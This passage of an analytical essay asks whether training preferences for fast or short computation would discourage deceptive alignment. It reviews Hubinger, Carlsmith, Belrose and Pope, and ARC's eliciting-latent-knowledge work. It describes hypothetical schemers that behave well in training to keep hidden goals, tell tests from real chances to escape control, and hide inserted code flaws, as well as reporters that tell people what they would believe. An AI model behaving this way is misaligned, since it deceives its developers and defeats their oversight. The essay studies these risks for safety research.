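where P₀ is the probability under the pretrained model. With β = 0.01 and a price of one millionth, going from 1,000 to 64,000 tokens costs about 9 bits, not far from the 6 bits in Kt. Doubling the length again costs another 9 bits, whereas Kt adds only one. A length penalty therefore resembles KT, the measure that adds description length and time directly, more than it resembles Levin's Kt. A fixed limit on the number of tokens resembles K^t, because it excludes longer chains without ranking those that fit.

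A model trained with a penalty on tokens can omit unnecessary words, do more work in each pass, or give up on problems that need long chains. Sheffield and colleagues mention a 2024 method by Deng and co-authors that trains a model to carry out several reasoning steps in one pass. In the cup task, a network that combined eight instructions at a time could write 128 arrangements instead of 1,024, but it would need either more layers or more weights for longer combinations. Penalising tokens therefore favours storing extra steps in the weights, which was unnecessary when the model could write out the full chain.

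If Tomlinson and colleagues' limits apply to real models, a length penalty can shorten chains only by a constant factor on their three problems, and however large the penalty, reliable chains must grow at least as fast as the input. The penalty also leaves the model's opaque serial depth unchanged, even if the shorter chains do more work per token.

### The bias of each step and of the whole chain

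Pretraining sets the probability of each next token, and reinforcement learning then favours some complete chains over others. Because it learns from chains that the model writes, it can reinforce only those that turn up. A chain of T tokens with probability P₀ takes about 1/P₀ attempts to find, or T/P₀ tokens in total if each attempt is about as long. The base-2 logarithm of this search cost is

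log₂(1/P₀) + log₂ T

This has the same form as Kt, with the negative log probability under the pretrained model in place of program length. Suppose that the model chooses a useful method once in a million attempts and then follows it without error. The choice contributes 20 bits, to which a chain of 1,000 tokens adds 10 and a chain of 64,000 adds 16. Given two equally likely methods with chains of these lengths, training would find the shorter one sooner even without a length penalty, but only by a factor of 64.

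Errors make this mild penalty on long chains much steeper. If each token has a 0.1% chance of ruining the answer, a chain of 1,000 tokens succeeds 37% of the time, which adds only 1.4 bits to the search effort. A chain of 64,000 tokens adds about 92 bits, so the model would almost never succeed. A model that finds and corrects its mistakes can avoid much of this penalty. One that can't has a strong bias towards short chains, even without an explicit penalty on length.

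Learning also shortens the search. If pretraining raises the chance of choosing the right method from one in a million to one in a thousand, it removes about 10 bits and makes the search about 1,000 times shorter. In Ebtekar and colleagues' terms, the method is more accessible from a vantage point that includes the pretrained weights. They also argue that reasoning modes are moving leading models towards universal computation, where short programs and speed priors are more natural comparisons than for a single forward pass.

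The whole system is therefore closer to a speed prior than a single pass is, because its running time can vary and affect which methods it learns. But pretraining determines which methods count as simple, and the penalty for time depends on the training recipe. The penalty can be a fixed limit, a deduction for each token, or only the difficulty of finding longer chains by search. Rewards for accuracy also favour longer chains when those chains solve more problems. Developers have so far relied on longer chains to improve their models, and Tomlinson and colleagues found that leading models often write many more tokens than the theoretical minimum. Any preference for fast computation in those models is evidently weaker than the preference for extra accuracy.

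## Whether safety arguments from the speed prior apply to real systems

Some AI safety researchers have hoped that a preference for fast computation would make trained models more honest. Their main worry is deceptive alignment, in which a model has a goal that its developers did not intend and behaves well in training only because it has worked out that training would otherwise change that goal. Once it gets a real opportunity to pursue the goal, it stops behaving well. In a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Evan Hubinger pointed out that such a model can behave exactly like an honest one throughout training. Inductive bias then determines whether training produces the deceptive model or the honest one.

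### The cost of working out why to comply

Suppose that training rewards good translations, and that one model has somehow acquired the long-term goal of collecting gold coins. Before it translates anything, it has to conclude that translating well now will help it collect coins later. A model that simply aims to translate well can skip this step. The argument from speed has four premises:

1. Both models have to do the work of translating.
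2. The deceptive model also has to work out, every time it runs, that it should translate well.
3. Training favours models that do less computation.
4. This preference outweighs any advantage the deceptive model has in other respects.

Hubinger accepts that deceptive models do extra computation, but thinks they have shorter descriptions. In his simplified picture, a capable model consists of a model of the world, a planning procedure and a goal. Honest and deceptive models need much the same world model and planning procedure, so they differ mainly in the goal. An honest model's goal has to specify what the developers want, which may be complicated. A deceptive model can have the simplest possible long-term goal, because any long-term goal gives it a reason to comply. While running, it works out what training rewards, so its weights don't have to specify this as a goal.

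On this view, a training preference for simplicity favours deception, while a preference for speed favours honesty. Hubinger expects simplicity to have the stronger effect, partly because he thinks a strong preference for speed would make models generalise badly. He says that if training favoured deception by only ten bits, a modest change to the process might reverse the preference, whereas a gap of 10,000 bits might require developers to redesign training completely. He doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

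### Storing the conclusion

A deceptive model may not have to repeat its reasoning about what training rewards. In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, Hubinger notes that a model with memory could work this out once, store the answer and look it up from then on. The extra computation would then be a look-up. Training could also store the answer in the weights.

Joe Carlsmith discusses this possibility in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether training will produce deceptive models, which he calls schemers. A stored conclusion takes up space in the weights, just as an honest model's goal does, so it reduces the deceptive model's advantage in description length. Training might also keep the stored conclusion but remove the goal that led to it, since that goal no longer contributes to good behaviour, in which case the model would no longer be deceptive.

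Other parts of the reasoning are harder to store because they depend on the situation. A deceptive model has to judge whether it has a real opportunity to escape human control or is facing a test. Carlsmith expects this to take more thought than the decision to comply, especially if developers set convincing traps. If the model also tries to undermine its developers during training, for example by inserting flaws into code, it has to hide what it does. But it can avoid this extra work by behaving perfectly until a clear opportunity arises.

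### Trading bits against steps

An anonymous essay, *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022), defends the argument from speed by comparing three imagined programs:

| Program | What it stores | What it works out on each run |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | A rule for identifying the task's objective | How to do the task |
| Fast deceptive | The same rule, a hidden goal and a test for whether training is over | The result of the test, then how to do the task |
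| Simple deceptive | A very simple hidden goal | Why to comply, what the objective is, then how to do the task |

The honest program is slightly shorter and slightly faster than the fast deceptive one, so it wins under any mixture of the two preferences. Against the simple deceptive program, it is faster but longer. It wins if

extra bits stored < r × extra steps saved

where r is the number of bits that the prior charges per step. The essay suggests that r is usually high enough, because finding a fact by search means considering several wrong candidates first, whereas a stored fact is available at once. In computer chess, for example, it takes an exponential increase in computing power to make up for a few years of improvements in the programs' heuristics. The essay describes this as an intuition and asks others to estimate r.

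Levin's Kt penalises the deceptive program very little for its extra reasoning. If the task takes 10,000 steps and the extra reasoning takes ten, the penalty is only log₂(10,010/10,000), or about 0.0014 bits, before rounding. The penalty reaches one bit only if the extra reasoning doubles the total running time. Schmidhuber's speed prior is even less favourable to the honest program because it counts program length twice. The argument therefore needs a much larger time penalty than these priors provide, such as a fixed number of bits per step.

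The essay also proposes a hard limit on how many times a network can repeat its layers. Developers would start with a low limit and raise it only if the network can't do the task. A deceptive program has to do all of the honest program's work and more, so the honest program should fit first. But if the extra reasoning takes only ten steps in 10,000, one more repetition would probably make room for both programs. Training the network again at each limit would also be expensive.

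The essay acknowledges two problems that would remain even if the method worked. A model might acquire an unintended goal early in training, before it understands its situation, and later use deception to keep it. The program that the essay calls honest might also pursue a goal that matches the developers' aims only on the training data.

### A fast search can find a slow algorithm

Paul Christiano conjectured that the fastest way to solve a problem never involves deception. Hubinger argued against this in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019), where he treated the smallest circuit as the fastest solution.

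Hubinger considers a large collection of tasks, such as classifying an image after seeing some labelled examples. The smallest circuit that does well on the whole collection might be one that learns. For each task, it would search for a policy (a rule for choosing actions or answers) that fits the examples, then run it. A preference for small circuits applies to the whole circuit, including the search, but the search can select policies by a different criterion. Suppose it finds a deceptive policy for one of the tasks. He then combines the tasks into one that begins by picking one of the originals at random. The same circuit is still the smallest that reaches the required average score, and it behaves deceptively on some inputs.

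A preference for speed can favour short, slow programs when a circuit has to search for a program before running it. Suppose the circuit tries programs in order of length, and one working program has 20 bits and runs for 100,000 steps, while another has 40 bits and runs for 100. If each attempt takes as long as the program that finally succeeds, finding the short, slow program takes about 10^11 steps and finding the long, fast one takes about 10^14. Finding and using the slow program is therefore faster overall, unless the circuit has to run the result a great many times. If short programs tend to be deceptive, as Hubinger believes, a preference for speed could produce deception in this way.

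A commenter pointed out that the proof doesn't use any property of deception, or even rely on the circuit performing a search. It shows that a collection of tasks with a deceptive smallest circuit exists if and only if a single such task exists, but not whether either exists. Hubinger replied that the search is there to make it plausible that such a task exists.

Another commenter asked why the smallest circuit wouldn't contain good policies or heuristics directly, since a search adds computation. Hubinger replied that with enough tasks, a general method takes a smaller circuit than a list of answers. For instance, a circuit that has to find the lowest point of many different bowl-shaped functions would probably do best to use something like gradient descent. This is a reasonable argument against a lookup table, but it doesn't show that small circuits would search for policies with goals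 of their own, because gradient descent on such a function finds only a number.

The argument therefore shows that a preference for small circuits does not guarantee honesty, but not that deception is likely. A model can also try few policies one after another in a single forward pass. It can try many more when it writes a chain of thought, because it can propose a method, test it and replace it.

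### How large the costs are

Carlsmith tries to estimate the size of the two effects. For speed, he imagines a network of 1,000 layers that can perform fewer than 10,000 serial steps per input. If the decision to comply takes ten steps, it uses about 0.1% of the computation that could have gone towards the task.

In his section on simplicity, he considers a network with a trillion weights. If at most 1% of them store concepts as complicated as honesty, and the network knows at least 10,000 such concepts, then each concept takes at most a million weights, or 0.0001% of the network. A deceptive model would save less than this, because it also needs the concept of honesty in order to appear honest. It saves only the weights needed to turn that concept into a goal. If the network had 2^50 concepts, a 50-bit address could pick out any of them. At one weight per bit, a simpler goal would save at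 most about 50 weights.

Carlsmith concludes that the loss of speed probably outweighs the gain in simplicity. But he gives neither much weight, because training may not be sensitive to such small differences. They could easily matter less than how long developers train the model or how much text they let it write. He also warns that a network might do the extra reasoning in parallel with the task.

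Hubinger measures simplicity by the length of a program that does the same thing as the network, but that length depends on the programming language. Carlsmith prefers to count the weights involved. He also doubts that training very strongly favours simple goals. If it did, and "maximise hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal, training should produce models with that goal even if hydrogen never came up.

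Comparing 0.1% with 0.0001% requires a conversion rate between computation and weights, as does the anonymous essay's inequality. In a real forward pass, finishing early saves no computation, so deceptive reasoning is at a disadvantage only if it takes layers or units away from useful work. Csordás and colleagues found that the second half of Llama 3.1 70B mostly refines the prediction of the next word, which suggests that a task could often start a few layers late without much loss in performance.

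However, a single pass may allow fewer serial steps than Carlsmith's example implies. Without writing any reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered only 34% of three-step factual questions. If deciding to comply takes ten look-ups, each depending on the one before, current models probably can't do it in a single pass. This would rule out a deceptive model that silently repeats the whole argument for every token, but not one that stores the conclusion or writes the argument out.

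### Counting deceptive models

The counting argument compares the number of honest and deceptive models that would earn a high reward. In the strict version that Carlsmith describes, an honest model needs a fairly specific goal to earn a high reward, whereas a deceptive one can have almost any long-term goal. Deceptive models are therefore more numerous, so we should expect training to produce one, other things being equal. Carlsmith prefers a "hazy" version, in which the many apparent ways to become deceptive are a reason to take the possibility seriously. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* generalises the argument to any space that contains far more Xs than Ys, where we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y.

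Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reject both versions in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They show that the same reasoning predicts that networks never generalise. In one experiment, a network learned four-digit addition from 992 examples and generalised to new pairs of numbers, although almost all the functions that fit the examples are useless on new pairs. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so 19,999^99,999,008 functions fit the examples.

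Networks can also represent functions that fit the training data but generalise badly. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded networks for failing on new data. Some of the resulting networks fitted the training set almost perfectly but did no better than chance on other data. These networks were often close, in weight space, to the ones that ordinary training finds.

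This objection is strong against counting functions or goals as if each were equally likely, but weaker against counting weight settings, because some functions take up far more of the weight space than others. Buzaglo and colleagues prove that a count of weight settings can predict generalisation correctly. For deception, the corresponding quantity is the share of weight settings fitting the training data that produce deceptive models, and the number of possible goals is a poor guide to that share.

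Belrose and Pope also doubt that networks have a separate goal that training could swap for a simpler one. In their view, a network learns many heuristics that apply in different situations, and people describe the resulting behaviour as pursuing a goal. If so, neither Hubinger's comparison of goals nor the anonymous essay's comparison of programs describes real networks.

They add two reasons to think networks are biased against deception. One is that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would struggle with chains of if-then reasoning. The parallel rules that language models use for arithmetic fit this description, but look-ahead in chess and the two-step path from Dallas to Austin show that training can produce short serial chains, and chain of thought allows much longer ones.

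The other reason is that networks favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a deceptive model has to change its behaviour abruptly in response to a subtle cue. But a rare change hardly affects average sensitivity. If a yes-or-no function of 1,000 bits gives the same answer on all but one in a million inputs, its average sensitivity is at most 0.002, compared with 1 for a function that copies a single bit. A bias towards low average sensitivity would therefore do little to prevent a model from behaving differently on very rare inputs.

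### Reporting what a model knows

A model can also mislead people without having a hidden goal, by telling them what they would believe anyway. Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu analyse this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). They imagine a large predictor that has learned a detailed model of the world, and a reporter that developers train to answer questions about it. The developers can train the reporter only on questions whose answers people can check.

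Two kinds of reporter would do well in training. A direct translator finds the answer in the predictor's model of the world. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the evidence. Their answers differ when the evidence would fool a person, for example about what a highly automated factory is really making. *Prizes for ELK proposals* (2022), ARC's call for solutions, adds that people could eventually understand the relevant facts, but not with the time and AI assistance available. Friedl and four co-authors (2026) formally defined the problem using diagrams of how an agent's decisions depend on what it observes.

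Christiano and his co-authors thought penalising computation might favour the direct translator. A human simulator has to reproduce all the reasoning a person would do to answer even one question, whereas the translator can look up something the predictor has already worked out.

The computation needed to simulate a person depends on how complicated human beliefs are, while the computation needed for translation grows with the predictor. For a large enough predictor, simulation therefore takes less computation. The argument for a speed prior then has to rely on real systems reasoning imperfectly. Extra computation always improves a reporter's answers somewhat, and the translator can use less of it because it reuses the predictor's work. Hubinger points out that this helps only if the training questions are so hard that a human simulator keeps making mistakes on them.

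Description length causes a similar problem. A program that simulates a person has a limited length, but a translator may need to get longer as the predictor gets more complicated, with no obvious upper limit. Hubinger thinks the argument fails here. A penalty on time alone can favour a lookup table, so the prior also has to penalise length, and the length penalty may favour the simulator by more than the time penalty favours the translator.

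ARC considered ways to put human simulators at a greater disadvantage. One is to check that a reporter's answers are consistent, so that a dishonest reporter has to maintain a convincing story. Christiano and his co-authors suspect that a dishonest reporter could pass such checks using an amount of computation that doesn't grow with the predictor, though they call their argument "very far from watertight". Another approach penalises reporters that would help someone predict human answers. *ELK prize results*, ARC's response to the proposals it received, objects that a human simulator could disguise its workings. If human simulation is much simpler and faster than translation, a disguised simulator could still be simpler and faster than a translator. ARC concluded in its 2021 report that penalising computation gives honest reporters a real advantage but doesn't solve the problem alone.

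Language models weaken that advantage further. They are pretrained to predict human text, so a model may already have computed what a person would say before a reporter runs. A reporter with only a few layers might be unable to simulate a person from scratch, but it could look up the model's existing prediction with as little computation as the truth.

### Which arguments survive

The kinds of bias discussed so far would affect the two arguments differently:

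| If training favours or imposes | Deceptive model's extra reasoning | Human simulation instead of honest reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Short descriptions | Adds nothing unless it needs extra code; a simpler goal may favour deception | Favoured when translation takes a longer program |
| Small circuits | Costs gates, but so does an honest model's more complicated goal | Costs gates unless the predictor already simulates people |
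| A fixed time limit | Excluded only if it doesn't fit | Excluded only if it doesn't fit |
| Fewer written tokens | Costs something only if the model writes it out | Costs something only if the model writes it out |

Neither argument holds if networks favour short descriptions. Both could hold if networks favour small circuits, since circuit size counts reasoning and stored information in the same unit. Hubinger considers circuit size the most promising option because developers would not have to decide how to weigh one against the other, but he knows of no reason why its weighting should favour honesty. The theory of real networks is also too imprecise to support either argument, since Jacot's bound is far too loose to show that a difference of 0.1% would affect training.

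A fixed limit on computation does not favour the faster of two models that both fit within it. The limit must also be high enough for the hardest inputs, which leaves spare computation on easy ones. For this reason, Paul Colognese argued in 2022 that developers should penalise average running time instead of setting a maximum. One of his proposals was a network that can stop at an early layer, with a penalty in training for stopping late. Unlike ordinary training, this would reward the network for omitting unnecessary reasoning, although a short deceptive calculation might still fit into the first layers.

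Chain of thought also makes running time vary between inputs. In his 2022 talk, Hubinger suggested that a preference for short chains could discourage deception on easy inputs, where the direct answer takes less work. He thought deception might still be the easiest option on inputs that need long and complicated reasoning anyway.

A length penalty may have only a slight effect. With a penalty of one millionth of a unit of reward per token and β = 0.01, as in the earlier example, 200 extra tokens about why to comply would make a chain of thought only about 2% less likely. Halving its probability would take about 7,000 extra tokens. The model could also avoid the penalty by reaching the same conclusion inside its forward passes or by relying on one stored in its weights.

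Carlsmith suggests both limiting models' computation and making them plan in text that people can read. These measures can conflict, because a penalty on every written token encourages a model to leave out reasoning that its developers could otherwise have checked.
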